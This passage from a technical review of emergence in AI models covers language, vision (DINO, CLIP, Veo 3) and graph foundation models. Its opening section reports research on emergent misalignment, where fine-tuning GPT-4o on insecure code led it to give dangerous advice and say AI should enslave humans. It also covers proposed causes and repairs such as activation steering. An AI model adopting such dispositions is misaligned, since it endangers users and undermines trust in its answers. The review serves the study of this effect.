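Cloud and colleagues made their misaligned teacher by a method that others had discovered by accident. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security holes and no warning about them. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also began to give dangerous advice and say that AI should enslave humans. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to 20% of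 a selected set of unrelated questions, and a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 did so for about 50%. The original GPT-4o gave none. Betley and colleagues first reported the effect in 2025 and named it emergent misalignment.

Training on insecure code did not make the model broadly misaligned when the user in the examples asked for such code, say for a security class. Betley and colleagues suggest that the assistant's apparent intent matters more than the code. Models trained to comply with harmful requests did not show the same broad misalignment either.

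The name "emergent misalignment" is somewhat misleading. Betley and colleagues chose it because researchers use "emergent" for unexpected behaviour found only in sufficiently large or able models. They did find higher rates of misalignment in stronger models, but they also cite work that found the effect in models with only half a billion parameters. The effect is unplanned emergence, since the developers trained the model to do one thing and got another. It is emergence with scale only in degree, if at all. It also differs from the Stanford report's main examples because it appears during fine-tuning, not pre-training.

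It is less clear whether the flaw is new or was already latent in the base model. One hypothesis is that the same internal features drive many kinds of bad behaviour, so training on insecure code strengthens all of them. Betley and colleagues cite a study that found such a feature, a "toxic persona". They also produced the effect in a Qwen model that had only been pre-trained, so later safety training cannot be the sole cause. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's activations on the test questions before fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) objects that most explanations rely on subjectively defined changes to a model's internals, and questions whether the broad change is surprising given the base model.

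If the tendency is latent in the base model, the systems built on it can inherit a flaw that tests of the base model miss, since GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers before it was fine-tuned. But *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that the cause remains contested. The size of the effect is also contested. Researchers usually have another language model judge the answers, and the misalignment rate can change substantially with a different judge or cut-off. The usual measure also fails to separate misalignment from a general loss of ability.

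### One repair for many systems

The case for sharing a base model is that developers can repair it once for everyone. Bommasani and Liang, who call consolidation a "double-edged sword," say that people can concentrate their work on robustness and bias on a few models, and every application can benefit. Sharing should also help with discovery, because when one company finds a flaw in a shared model, the others know to check for it.

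Fine-tuning can overwrite corrections to a base model's biases as well as the biases themselves. Steed and colleagues found that removing gender associations from RoBERTa did little to reduce bias in the systems they built on it. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) reports more success with a different method. The researchers first fine-tuned a language model to be less biased, then replaced its final layer and fine-tuned it again without further measures against bias. They found that the first step could reduce bias in the final model on tasks that included hate speech detection and occupation prediction. In work on emergent misalignment, however, fine-tuning on 6,000 examples was enough to undo much of GPT-4o's good behaviour.

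Repairs also spread less automatically than the argument implies. An application that only prompts a model benefits as soon as it switches to the repaired version. A fine-tuned system has its own copy of the old parameters, so its developers must fine-tune the new version and test it again. Someone also has to make the repair first, and Steinhardt noted in 2021 that even known problems, such as harmful stereotypes, remained unfixed.

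Sometimes developers can repair the adapted system directly, using its resemblance to the base. Betley and colleagues cite work in which a little more training on harmless examples, even ones from another field, notably reduced emergent misalignment. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a repair that needs no retraining. The researchers fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice, which raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. They took a vector for honesty from the original model and added it to the activations of the misaligned one. The vector still worked because fine-tuning had not changed the direction that represents honesty. The repaired model did better than the original on a separate honesty test, but it still gave misaligned answers more than 20% of the time.

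## The two properties in image and video models

Vision researchers were writing about emergence some months before the Stanford report. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, April 2021) introduced DINO, a way of training image networks without labels, and reported that the networks could outline objects without having been taught to. Later claims concern video generators and CLIP, which matches pictures with text. Nearly all of these are claims of unplanned emergence, and few of the studies found an ability that smaller models lacked.

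### Object outlines in attention maps

A vision Transformer cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. One extra token, the class token, gathers information about the whole image. DINO trains two copies of such a network, a student and a teacher, on different crops of the same photograph. The teacher receives only large crops, while the student receives small ones too. Training adjusts the student to reduce

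loss = −Σ P_teacher(large crop) × log P_student(another crop)

so that its output for one crop matches the teacher's output for another. The teacher's parameters are a moving average of the student's. Nothing in this procedure marks where an object is.

In the last layer, the class token gives an attention weight to every patch. Caron and colleagues kept the patches with the highest weights, up to 60% of the total weight, and compared that region with hand-drawn outlines. They scored the overlap by dividing the area the two regions shared by the total area they covered together. DINO scored 45.9%, compared with 27.3% for the same network trained on labels and 22.0% for one with random parameters.

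This is good evidence of unplanned emergence but not of emergence with scale, because every network in the test had 21 million parameters. In a second test, which tracked objects through videos by matching patches between frames, going from 21 to 85 million parameters raised the score by only 0.5 to 1.5 points. Halving the width of the patches, which adds no parameters, raised it by 8 to 9 points.

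The outlines do not depend on DINO's particular method either. *Teaching Matters* (2022) found similar outlines in networks trained by three other self-supervised methods. The late layers of label-trained networks and CLIP did much worse, though their earlier layers came closer. *Emergence of Segmentation with Minimalistic White-Box Transformers* (2023) obtained outlines with ordinary training on labels by changing the Transformer's design. *ViTAMINS* (2026) still calls it unclear whether the property is exclusive to DINO-style training, but the two earlier results are strong evidence that it is not.

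### What larger models lost

Outlines do not improve reliably with scale. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) tested DINO and its larger successor DINOv2 with LOST, an algorithm that locates objects from a network's features without labels. Using DINO's features, LOST located an object correctly in 61.9% of the images in a standard collection, but using DINOv2's, it did so in only 35.3%.

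About 2% of DINOv2's tokens had roughly ten times the usual magnitude. These outliers mostly sat on plain background, where a patch looks like its neighbours. A simple classifier could recover an ordinary token's position in the image 41.7% of the time, but an outlier's only 22.8%. A classifier given one outlier could identify the type of aircraft in a photograph 79.1% of the time, compared with 17.1% for an ordinary token. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the network had learned to discard uninformative patches and use their tokens to store information about the whole image.

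"Vision Transformers Need Registers" reports outliers in only the three largest of six DINOv2 sizes, and only after a third of the training. This is better evidence of emergence with scale than the outlines provide, but the emergent behavior was a side effect that made the model worse at finding objects. Adding a few blank tokens, called registers, to the input gave the network another place to store the information. The outliers disappeared, and LOST's success rate rose to 55.4%.

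The size threshold did not hold for other model families. In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) found outliers in small versions of OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, and of DeiT-III, a network trained with labels. One small OpenCLIP model had at least as many outliers as a much larger one.

Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, found a different problem when they trained a network with 6.7 billion parameters, about six times as many as the largest DINOv2. Its accuracy at classifying whole images improved throughout training, but its accuracy at segmentation, which means labelling every part of an image, began to fall after about 200,000 steps and ended below its early level. The network's representations of unrelated patches were becoming too similar.

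To correct this, Siméoni and colleagues saved an early copy of the network and added a penalty:

penalty = ‖X Xᵀ − X₀ X₀ᵀ‖²

Each row of X describes one patch in the current network, and X₀ holds the same descriptions from the early copy. The product X Xᵀ gives the similarity between every pair of patches, so the descriptions can change as long as these similarities stay the same. This technique, called Gram anchoring, raised the score on one segmentation test from 50.3 to 55.7, while accuracy on ImageNet barely changed.

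DINOv3 was better at finding objects than both its predecessors, but by then its developers were deliberately training for good local features. The ability was emergent in DINO, in the 2021 sense, but at least partly designed in DINOv3. The effect of the design also varies with network size. *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (2026) tested a variant of Gram anchoring that started from a DINO checkpoint. The variant helped a medium-sized network match the same point across different views, but in a larger network it mainly made the patches' appearance easier to recover.

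### CLIP and the sudden onset of reading

CLIP consists of an image network and a text network, trained together so that a picture's representation lies close to that of its own caption and far from those of other captions. To classify a picture, a user writes a short description of each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the one whose representation is closest to the picture's. This takes no labelled examples. Darcet and colleagues trained an OpenCLIP model that correctly classified 59.9% of ImageNet pictures this way, with 1,000 classes to choose from.

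The term "emergent" fits this ability poorly. Nobody trained the model on ImageNet's labels, but matching a picture with a short description is almost exactly what it was trained to do. The ability also develops gradually during training, as Park, Chun and colleagues (2025) found in *Emergence of Text Readability in Vision Language Models*.

Park and colleagues found that reading develops differently. They made 3,000 pictures of written captions and tested whether a CLIP model could match each picture with the right text. They trained models on 256 million, 640 million and 1.28 billion image-caption pairs, saving 32 checkpoints per run. In every run, the score stayed low until about 200 million pairs and then rose sharply. That point came more than three-quarters of the way through the shortest run but less than a sixth of the way through the longest, so the amount of data mattered more than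 the training schedule. They also tested 114 public models and found that reading appeared once accuracy on ImageNet reached about 40%. This resembles the loss threshold that Du and colleagues found in language models.

However, a model gets credit only if it ranks the right text first, so moving the right text from 2,000th place to second earns nothing. The average rank of the right text would be a better test of whether the ability to read appeared suddenly. In the shortest run, checkpoints were only 8 million pairs apart, so wide gaps between them don't explain the apparent suddenness there.

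A larger CLIP model followed the same pattern and ended up reading better. The study is therefore evidence of an abrupt change during training, not of an ability that small models lack. Park and colleagues cite another study that does report such an ability. Large CLIP models, but not small ones, focus on part of a picture when it is circled in red. In both cases the training data could have taught the skill, since pictures on the web include written captions and red circles.

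### Video generators and untrained tasks

Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, made a broader claim about Veo 3, a video generator from Google DeepMind, where they work. They gave it a written instruction and a picture to use as the first frame, and it produced an eight-second video. To find the edges in a photograph, for example, they asked for a video in which the edges turn into black outlines and everything else fades away. They tested 62 tasks informally and seven with more careful measurement, using 18,384 videos in all.

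| Task | Veo 3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Finding edges | 0.77 | 0.90 for the best specialised model |
| Outlining objects in easy pictures | 0.74 | 0.73 for Nano Banana, an image editor; higher for SAM 2, a specialised model |
| Solving 5×5 mazes | 78% | 14% for Veo 2 |
| Separating and lining up animals | 93% | About chance for Veo 2 |

These are the best results from ten attempts. If all the mazes were equally hard, a model with a 14% chance of solving a maze on each attempt would solve 78% of them at least once in ten attempts, since 1 − 0.86¹⁰ = 0.78. The same calculation gives Veo 2 about 1.5% per attempt. Veo 3 is still far better, but the 78% figure doesn't mean that it solves most mazes on a single attempt. In the informal tests, Wiedemer and colleagues counted any success in 12 attempts as a sign of ability. A model that succeeds 5% of the time would pass that test almost half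 the time.

Some of the ability may also come from another model. Google's service uses a language model to rewrite the user's prompt, and Wiedemer and colleagues think that this language model probably solved the Sudoku puzzles. It is a less likely explanation for the mazes and some other key tasks, because they found that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, could not reliably solve those from the picture alone.

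Wiedemer and colleagues call these abilities emergent in the 2021 sense, because nobody explicitly trained Veo 3 for the tasks. A stricter claim would be that Veo 3 did not learn them from anything in its training data, and checking that would require access to the data. One result suggests the data helped. Veo 3 outlined objects better against a green background than a white one, possibly because so many videos use green screens.

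Veo 2 is an earlier version, not a smaller model of the same family, so comparing it with Veo 3 cannot show emergence with scale. The gains could come from size, data or training methods. Guo, Chen and colleagues also tested Veo 3 in *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* (2025) and judged it "not yet reliable" as a reasoner on its own. It did well at keeping short scenes consistent but worse at long chains of cause and effect. Both studies date from 2025, so neither shows the limits of newer video models.

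The comparisons across sizes show which sense of emergence each case supports:

| Case | Sizes compared | Sense of emergence |
|---|---|---|
| Object outlines in DINO | One in the main test, two in video tracking | Unplanned |
| Outlier tokens in DINOv2 | Six | Unplanned, and with scale in this family |
| Classification by CLIP | Two, both improving gradually in training | Unplanned only in a weak sense |
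| Reading by CLIP | Two | Unplanned, and apparently abrupt in training |
| Untrained tasks in Veo 3 | None | Unplanned, as far as outsiders can tell |

### How to manufacture a jump

As far as Schaeffer and colleagues knew in 2023, nobody had reported abrupt new abilities in vision models, which made vision a good place to test their argument about scoring. They produced jumps in the scores of three kinds of small network that were improving smoothly, so a jump in a graph is not enough to show that a network changed suddenly.

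They trained convolutional networks of different sizes to recognise handwritten digits. Accuracy on single digits rose smoothly with size. They then gave a network credit only if it classified every digit in a set of K correctly. As with the tokens of a sum, the chance of getting them all right is the chance of getting one right raised to the power K:

| Accuracy on one digit | All of 3 correct | All of 10 correct |
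|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 51% | 11% |
| 90% | 73% | 35% |
| 95% | 86% | 60% |
| 99% | 97% | 90% |

When the sets were large and the graph showed only a few network sizes, the improvement looked like a sudden new ability. The formula fits better here than for sums because the digits are independent test pictures.

They got a similar result with Transformers that classified characters from Omniglot, a collection of handwriting in many alphabets. Accuracy on single characters rose steadily, but the share of three-character sequences classified entirely correctly rose abruptly, in a curve much like GPT-3's on MMLU.

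The remaining experiment used a threshold instead of a set. An autoencoder squeezes a picture through a narrow layer and tries to rebuild it. As Schaeffer and colleagues widened the layer, the average error fell smoothly. They then invented a score:

reconstruction score = share of test pictures with an error below c

For some values of c, this score stayed near zero and then rose sharply. To see why, suppose that c is 0.004 and that the errors on individual pictures are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5 times the average. The score is 0% when the average error is 0.008 or more, 17% when it is 0.006, 50% when it is 0.004, and 100% when it is below about 0.0027. The score therefore rises from 0% to 100% as the average error falls by a factor of three.

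These experiments used the same networks for both curves, so only the score can have created the jump. They show that researchers can manufacture a jump, but they don't show how many published jumps arose that way, because Schaeffer and colleagues picked scores that would produce the effect. Each reported jump therefore needs its own check, with a finer score applied to the same outputs. Darcet and colleagues' outlier tokens are less open to this objection because they appear in the tokens' magnitudes, which are continuous.

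### From separate networks to shared backbones

In vision, task versatility is better established than abrupt emergence. Since the early 2010s, engineers have reused networks trained on ImageNet, usually by fine-tuning a copy for each task. The newer approach shares one frozen network, called a backbone, between tasks. Siméoni and colleagues compared frozen backbones by training a single linear layer on top for segmentation and depth estimation, and they trained nothing for matching points between images.

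| Frozen backbone | Trained on | Segmentation, ADE20k (higher is better) | Depth error, NYUv2 (lower is better) | Points matched, SPair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | Images | 55.9 | 0.309 | 58.7% |
| AM-RADIOv2.5 | Outputs of several other models | 53.0 | 0.340 | 56.8% |
| DINOv2 | Images | 49.5 | 0.372 | 56.1% |
| Web-DINO | Images | 42.7 | 0.466 | 32.2% |
| SigLIP 2 | Images and text | 42.7 | 0.494 | 42.6% |
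| PEcore | Images and text | 38.9 | 0.590 | 23.1% |

Size alone does not explain these results. Web-DINO has about as many parameters as DINOv3 but does worse on all three tests than DINOv2, which is about a sixth of the size. SigLIP 2 and PEcore, which learned from captions as CLIP did, are much better at identifying what a picture contains than at locating things in it.

With a more elaborate trained component, DINOv3 scored 66.1 on COCO, a standard test of object detection, and 63.0 on ADE20k. Siméoni and colleagues, who work for Meta, the maker of DINOv3, report that it outperformed specialised systems whose developers had fine-tuned the whole network. Their choice of training data probably helped. They searched for images similar to those in datasets relevant to later tasks, and drew a tenth of the training batches from ImageNet. In a shorter trial, a model trained on their mixture scored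 87.0% at identifying species, compared with 70.1% for one trained on unselected images. DINOv3's versatility therefore comes partly from preparation for familiar kinds of test.

A frozen backbone is also less general than a model that people can prompt. In these 2025 results, DINOv3 beat specialist models, but it needs a trained component for each new kind of output and a separately trained text network to match pictures with words. Veo 3 needs neither, but it did worse than the specialists at finding edges and outlining objects.

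### Versatility and actual reuse

Vision has clear examples of actual reuse, which is separate from high scores. *GramLoop* (2026) uses a frozen DINOv3 as the base for a method that labels the parts of an image. *Unlocking Generalization in Polyp Segmentation with DINO Self-Attention "keys"* (2025) uses DINO's attention features to outline polyps in medical images.

*HERO* (2026), which presents a model for microscope images of tissue, applies DINOv3's Gram anchoring but uses an early copy of its own network as the anchor. Siméoni and colleagues also applied their DINOv3 training method to satellite images. Both are examples of consolidation of methods.

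Testing a model in a benchmark also doesn't show that people have adopted it. *UltraBench 2* (2026), a benchmark for ultrasound images, includes four versions of DINOv3 as general-purpose baselines. All four are smaller networks that Meta trained to imitate the 6.7-billion-parameter model, so counting them as four independent bases would overstate the variety of models available.

Even competing backbones are often related. AM-RADIO was trained to combine the outputs of DINOv2, CLIP and other models, and Siméoni and colleagues used DINOv2 to sort the training images for DINOv3. It is therefore unsafe to treat such models as independent, although these links do not prove that they share flaws.

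These examples show that reuse occurs, but not how concentrated it is. The evidence on Veo 3 as a general vision tool shows only that it is versatile. Wiedemer and colleagues predict that video models will replace most specialised vision models once they are cheap and reliable enough. Ten eight-second attempts at a single edge map come to 1,920 frames at 24 frames a second, while a specialised model needs to produce only one image.

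## Emergence in graph models

A text is a line of tokens and a picture is a grid of patches, so the input to a language or vision model always has the same basic layout. A graph consists of nodes and edges that can join them in any pattern, so it has no fixed layout. The nodes and edges might be atoms and chemical bonds in a molecule, or people and friendships in a social network. Graphs also vary in size, from a dozen or so nodes in a small molecule to billions in some social networks.

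### Graph tasks and graph neural networks

Researchers sort graph tasks by what the model has to judge. A node-level task concerns a single node, for example whether an account in a social network is fake. An edge-level task concerns a pair of nodes. The most common is link prediction, for example whether two people are likely to become friends. A graph-level task concerns a whole graph, for example whether a molecule blocks HIV.

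The usual tool is a graph neural network. Each node starts with a list of numbers that describes it, such as an atom's element and charge. Each layer combines every node's list with those of its neighbours and passes the result through learned weights. After two layers, an atom's list can reflect anything within two bonds of it. For a graph-level task, the network then merges all the lists into one.

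The simplest way to combine lists is to average them. Suppose that Dana knows Eli, Eli knows Fay, and their starting values are 1, 0 and 0. In each round, everyone takes the average of their own value and their friends' values:

| Round | Dana | Eli | Fay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.22 |

Information about Dana reaches Fay in the second round, but the gap between them halves each round. After ten rounds it is about 0.001, which makes them hard to distinguish. Researchers call this over-smoothing. Learned weights make real networks more complicated, but over-smoothing is one reason most graph neural networks have only a few layers.

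### Three abilities that graph models might show

In their 2023 survey, Liu and colleagues define a graph foundation model as one that is "expected to benefit from the pre-training of broad graph data" and that people can adapt to many graph tasks. Since the definition requires only an expected benefit, a model could meet that part of the definition even if pre-training turned out not to help it.

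They use "emergence" to mean abilities that appear with scale, and they hope for in-context learning, graph reasoning and generating graphs without examples. They say "only a few works" had explored such abilities in graph models, and cite three.

In-context learning is the clearest case of an ability that developers trained for directly. *PRODIGY* (2023) turns a task into a "prompt graph", which links a few labelled examples to the cases the model has to classify. The model can then handle new tasks on new graphs without fine-tuning. Its developers designed both the architecture and the pre-training tasks to produce this ability, which may be just as useful as GPT-3's unplanned in-context learning. PRODIGY's ability could still be emergent with scale, if someone trained the system at several sizes and found that the small versions could not learn from examples.

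Liu and colleagues use "graph reasoning" to mean breaking a problem into steps that follow the graph's structure, as in finding the shortest route between two nodes. Most of the systems in Wang, Liu and colleagues' (2025) survey of graph foundation models do this with a language model. GraphWiz trains one to write out its steps. GraphTool-Instruction has the language model formulate a request to an external tool, which may do the actual graph calculation. If a language model developed the ability to find routes without being trained for it, that would be a good example of unplanned emergence, but it would be little evidence about the effects of pre-training on graphs.

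Graph generation raises both problems. Wang and colleagues report that LGGM, a model pre-trained on more than 5,000 graphs from 13 domains, can generate kinds of graphs it has not seen. Users can also describe the graph they want in words, and a language model supplies the knowledge to interpret the description. LGGM was trained to generate graphs, so its results show a trained skill extending to new domains.

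### When "emergence" means a falling error

In their discussion of emergence, Wang and colleagues do not cite a test of any of these abilities at different model sizes. They describe emergence as significant improvement from more parameters, data and computation, and say that scaling laws characterise it. Wei and colleagues meant nearly the opposite, since they thought scaling laws could not predict emergent abilities.

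Xia and Huang (2024) use both meanings of emergence in *AnyGraph*. They list "scaling law emergence" among their model's strengths and also report "emergent abilities" in the narrower sense. As the model grew, its performance on graphs it had not trained on sometimes stalled and then improved suddenly.

AnyGraph contains several small networks, called experts, and sends each graph to the one that seems to suit it best. Xia and Huang trained 18 versions, varying either the model size or the amount of training data. The versions that varied in model size are listed below, with weight counts estimated from the number of experts and layers and the width of each layer.

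| Versions | What changed | Approximate number of weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | Width, from 64 to 512 | 4,000 to 260,000 |
| 5 to 7 | Layers per expert, from 1 to 8 | 520,000 to 2.1 million |
| 8 to 10 | Experts, from 1 to 8 | 4.2 million to 17 million |
| 11 | Width, from 512 to 1,024 | 67 million |

A stall followed by a jump could therefore mean that adding layers did not help but adding experts did. This is plausible because a version with a single expert did much worse on unseen graphs in Xia and Huang's other tests. A wider version also takes in more numbers describing each node, so it gets more information as well as more parameters.

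The scoring method could also create jumps in the results. For link prediction, Xia and Huang measured the share of true links that the model ranked among its top 20 candidates, so moving a true link from 500th place to 21st did not raise the score. They also weighted each dataset's result by its number of test cases, which lets a large dataset dominate the average. In one of their two groups of graphs, a single protein network has about three-quarters of all the edges. Most importantly, every version of the model was tested on link prediction, the same task it was trained on, so a sudden improvement is not a new ability.

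### GraphBFF

A much larger experiment came from Meta in February 2026. In *Billion-Scale Graph Foundation Models*, Bechler-Speicher, Gottlieb and colleagues (2026) introduced GraphBFF, a method for pre-training Transformers on very large graphs, and used it to train a 1.4-billion-parameter model. Their data was a private company graph with about 50 billion nodes and edges in all. Its nodes were of 12 kinds, and its edges stood for 20 kinds of relation, among them social, business and financial ones.

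They hid some of the edges, mixed them with an equal number of random unconnected pairs, and trained the model to tell which pairs were connected. One billion edges served as training examples. The run took at most 12 hours on 64 processors.

A Transformer for text can let every token attend to every other, which would be impossible with billions of nodes. In GraphBFF, a node attends only to nodes near it, through two components. The first, which holds about 85% of the parameters, handles each type of relation separately so that common relations do not outweigh rare ones. The second mixes all types but samples at most ten random neighbours at each of two steps from the node.

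Bechler-Speicher and colleagues tested the model on ten company tasks, seven concerning nodes and three concerning edges, in areas such as finance and security. The nodes in these tasks were not in the pre-training data or connected to it. The researchers froze the model and trained a small predictor, with at most two layers, on its representations. For comparison, they trained networks of similar size to the predictor on each task from scratch, including graph Transformers and one plain network that ignored the edges.

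The small predictor performed best on all ten tasks. The score for nine of them was the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 100 if the model ranks every positive case above every negative one. The predictor scored 88.1 on Task 1, compared with 76.9 for the best competitor, and 95.2 on Task 9, compared with 63.7. On Task 7, which required predicting a number, its average error was 0.018, compared with 0.032 for the plain network.

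This is good evidence that pre-training helped, though the largest margin is partly due to weak competitors. On Task 9 the best competitor was the plain network, and two well-known graph Transformers scored below 40. The result also depended on how much of the surrounding graph the model was given. On Task 5 the predictor scored 61 with one step of context, 84 with two and 96 with three. The plain network scored 91, so the predictor beat it only with three steps.

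None of this is evidence of emergence with scale, because Bechler-Speicher and colleagues tested only one size of pre-trained model on the ten tasks. The closest they came to comparing sizes was a test in which they removed one attention component at a time. Without the component that holds most of the parameters, scores fell by 17 to 30 points on most tasks. But removing it took away both most of the model's capacity and its ability to treat relations differently, so the drop does not show the effect of size alone.

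They also report results with few or no labelled examples. With ten examples per class, the predictor scored 87.4 on Task 9. This is not in-context learning, since the researchers trained a new predictor on those examples. For the three edge tasks, they also used the link predictor from pre-training with no further training at all:

| Context | Task 8 | Task 9 | Task 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 54.2 | 77.1 | 73.1 |
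| Two steps | 55.4 | 39.5 | 53.2 |
| Three steps | 49.9 | 41.2 | 73.8 |

The best result on Task 10 was about 10 points above any graph network trained on that task. This is unplanned emergence in the same weak sense as CLIP's classification of pictures, because the model was trained to judge whether an edge belongs in a graph. Its performance is also erratic. On Task 9, one step of context works but two steps do not, and someone with no labelled examples would have no way of knowing that.

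### What GraphBFF's scaling law measures

Bechler-Speicher and colleagues did vary size when they measured the pre-training loss. They used nine model sizes, from 1 million to 4 billion parameters, and eight data sizes, from 300,000 to 1 billion training edges. They measured the loss on about 6 million edges from a separate part of the graph, and fitted a formula of the kind used for language models:

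L(N, D) = L∞ + (Nc / N)^0.703 + (Dc / D)^0.188

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of distinct training edges, and L∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. The fitted constants are about 21,000 for Nc and 4.7 for Dc. Doubling the parameters multiplies the middle term by 0.61, and doubling the data multiplies the last term by 0.88.

Bechler-Speicher and colleagues conclude that model and data must grow together, since adding to one eventually stops helping if the other stays fixed. Their constants also indicate which was in shorter supply. With 1 billion training edges, the data term is about 0.027. The model term is:

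| Parameters | Model term |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.066 |
| 10 million | 0.013 |
| 100 million | 0.003 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.0004 |

By this rough calculation, a model with 10 million parameters was already limited more by lack of data than by lack of parameters. The exponents are much larger than the 0.076 and 0.095 that Kaplan and colleagues found for text, but that does not mean graph models learn faster, because the tasks and formulas differ. A graph model decides whether an edge is real, which is a yes-or-no question, while a language model chooses among thousands of tokens. The GraphBFF formula, unlike theirs, also has a separate term for the loss that cannot be removed.

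The smooth curve doesn't show whether larger versions gained new abilities. Suppose the model suddenly learned to recognise a pattern of fraud that matters for one test edge in 10,000, and its loss on those edges fell from 0.69, the value for a coin toss, to zero. The average loss would fall by only about 0.00007, too little to notice on a graph. Experiments on language models have found skills that appeared abruptly while the loss fell smoothly. The loss might also fall because the model became slightly better at judging common edges, without gaining any new ability.

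To find out, one could run the ten tasks on each of the nine sizes. Meta has already trained those models, so the remaining work would be to freeze each one and fit small predictors, which would take less compute than training did.

Only Meta can do this, because the graph is private and the tasks are numbered rather than named. Outsiders cannot repeat the measurements, check how closely the tasks resemble the pre-training data, or look for other abilities in the model's training record. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues call their work a reproducible blueprint, and other companies with large graphs could follow it. Success would show that the method works elsewhere, but failure would be hard to interpret. The scaling law comes from one graph and, as Bechler-Speicher and colleagues acknowledge, may not hold for graphs with a different structure.

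Poor access is common in research on scaling, though usually for a different reason than here, where code alone would not be enough. *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (2025) surveyed 45 papers that propose scaling laws and found that 29 did not share their training code.

### Scaling on public graphs

Earlier studies used public data, so others can check them, but their results conflict. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Neural Scaling Laws on Graphs*, trained networks on labelled examples and found that error closely followed a power law, falling as they widened the models or added data. Their main tests used 3.7 million molecules and 158,000 protein networks, and their largest models had 100 million parameters.

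In *Do Neural Scaling Laws Exist on Graph Self-Supervised Learning?*, Ma, Mao and colleagues (2024) tested pre-training without labels, which is closer to how developers make foundation models. They pre-trained networks by four methods, froze them and trained a simple classifier on their output. When they made the networks deeper, the pre-training loss usually followed a scaling law closely, but the classifier's performance did not. The table shows how well the scaling curves fit the results on a set of about 41,000 molecules, where 1 is a perfect fit and 0 means the curve explains none of the variation.

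| Pre-training method | Fit for pre-training loss | Fit for classifier's score |
|---|---|---|
| GraphCL | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| JOAO | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| InfoGraph | 0.99 | 0.42 |
| GraphMAE | 0.73 | 0.00 |

More pre-training data did not reliably help the classifier either. The pre-training and task data came from the same collection, so a mismatch between domains cannot explain this. Ma and colleagues attribute it to a gap between what the pre-training tasks train for and what the later task requires. A good fit also doesn't guarantee a large gain. On a set of Reddit discussions, three methods had fits of 0.95 or more for the classifier's score, but the gains were tiny.

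These results do not contradict GraphBFF's, since Ma and colleagues used different pre-training tasks and far less data. They show that a well-behaved loss curve does not guarantee better performance on a graph task. In *Towards Graph Foundation Models* (2024), widening the model from 128 to 2,048 units improved results in every domain, but adding pre-training data produced no clear trend, even with more than 30 graphs.

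The evidence for scaling is more consistent for molecules. Wang and colleagues cite exponents of 0.17 and 0.26 from work on large chemical models, and describe a model pre-trained on about 120 million atomic systems that needed little labelled data for new tasks. They suggest that molecules, like language, have parts with a stable meaning, since a carbon atom is the same in every dataset.

In other graphs, the people who build the graph decide what an edge means. *Graph Foundation Models are Already Here* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two standard datasets built on the same network of scientific papers. The task is to predict a paper's subject in one and its year in the other. Papers mostly cite others on their own subject, so a neighbour's label is a good guess in the first dataset. It is a poor guess in the second because papers cite work from earlier years. Errors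 in the data can also hide progress. In CiteSeer, a popular dataset of papers, more than 15% of the labels are wrong, so even a model that predicted every true label would score below 85%.

### Why a series of sizes is hard to build

A test for emergence with scale needs models that differ in size and as little else as possible. Public graphs are small for training the larger models. The 38 datasets that Xia and Huang combined have 199 million edges in total, a fifth of the number that GraphBFF used just as training examples. When a model is too large for its data, it memorises the training examples and does worse on new ones. Liu, Zhao and colleagues saw this with 438,000 molecules, where performance followed the scaling law at small model sizes, then dropped at around 10 million parameters. An ability that needs 100 million parameters could not appear with so little data.

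Making graph models larger by adding layers is hard because of over-smoothing and a related problem called over-squashing. If everyone in a social network has 100 friends, up to a million people lie three steps away, and a three-layer neural network has to compress information about all of them into one short list of numbers. Liu, Zhao and colleagues tried three, four and five layers in four kinds of network. Two kinds did best with three layers, one with four and one with five. Kaplan and colleagues found that depth made little difference to language models of a given size, but in a series of graph models with different depths, performance can rise and fall for reasons unrelated to the number of parameters. GraphBFF's 1.4-billion-parameter model has only five layers, so most of its size comes from something other than depth.

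Researchers also have no agreed unit for the amount of graph data. Text is measured in tokens, but counting graphs gives a molecule with 10 edges the same weight as a network with 10,000. Liu, Zhao and colleagues split a set of molecules into a simpler and a more complex half with equal numbers of graphs, and models trained on the two halves followed clearly different scaling curves. The curves were much closer when each part had the same number of edges instead, so they recommend counting nodes or edges. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues count only the distinct edges that the model has to predict, excluding those it sees as context. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Domain Riemannian Graph Gluing for Building Graph Foundation Models*, report a "geometric scaling law" that measures data in whole datasets. A claim that an ability appears after a certain amount of data could therefore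 mean something different in each of these papers.

Computation is even harder to compare. For a language model with a fixed input length, it is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, because every token takes about the same amount of computation. In a graph model, the computation for each training edge depends on how many nodes surround it. In a social network where everyone has 10 friends, a person has at most about 100 friends of friends, but if everyone has 1,000 friends, that number could reach a million. Sampling a fixed number of neighbours limits the computation but hides part of the graph from the model. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues conclude that no universal formula can calculate training computation from model size and the number of labelled edges. If researchers plotted a graph model's abilities against computation, as Wei and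 colleagues did for language models, the position of any jump would depend on the graph and the sampling method as well as on the model.

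## Whether one graph model can serve many tasks and domains

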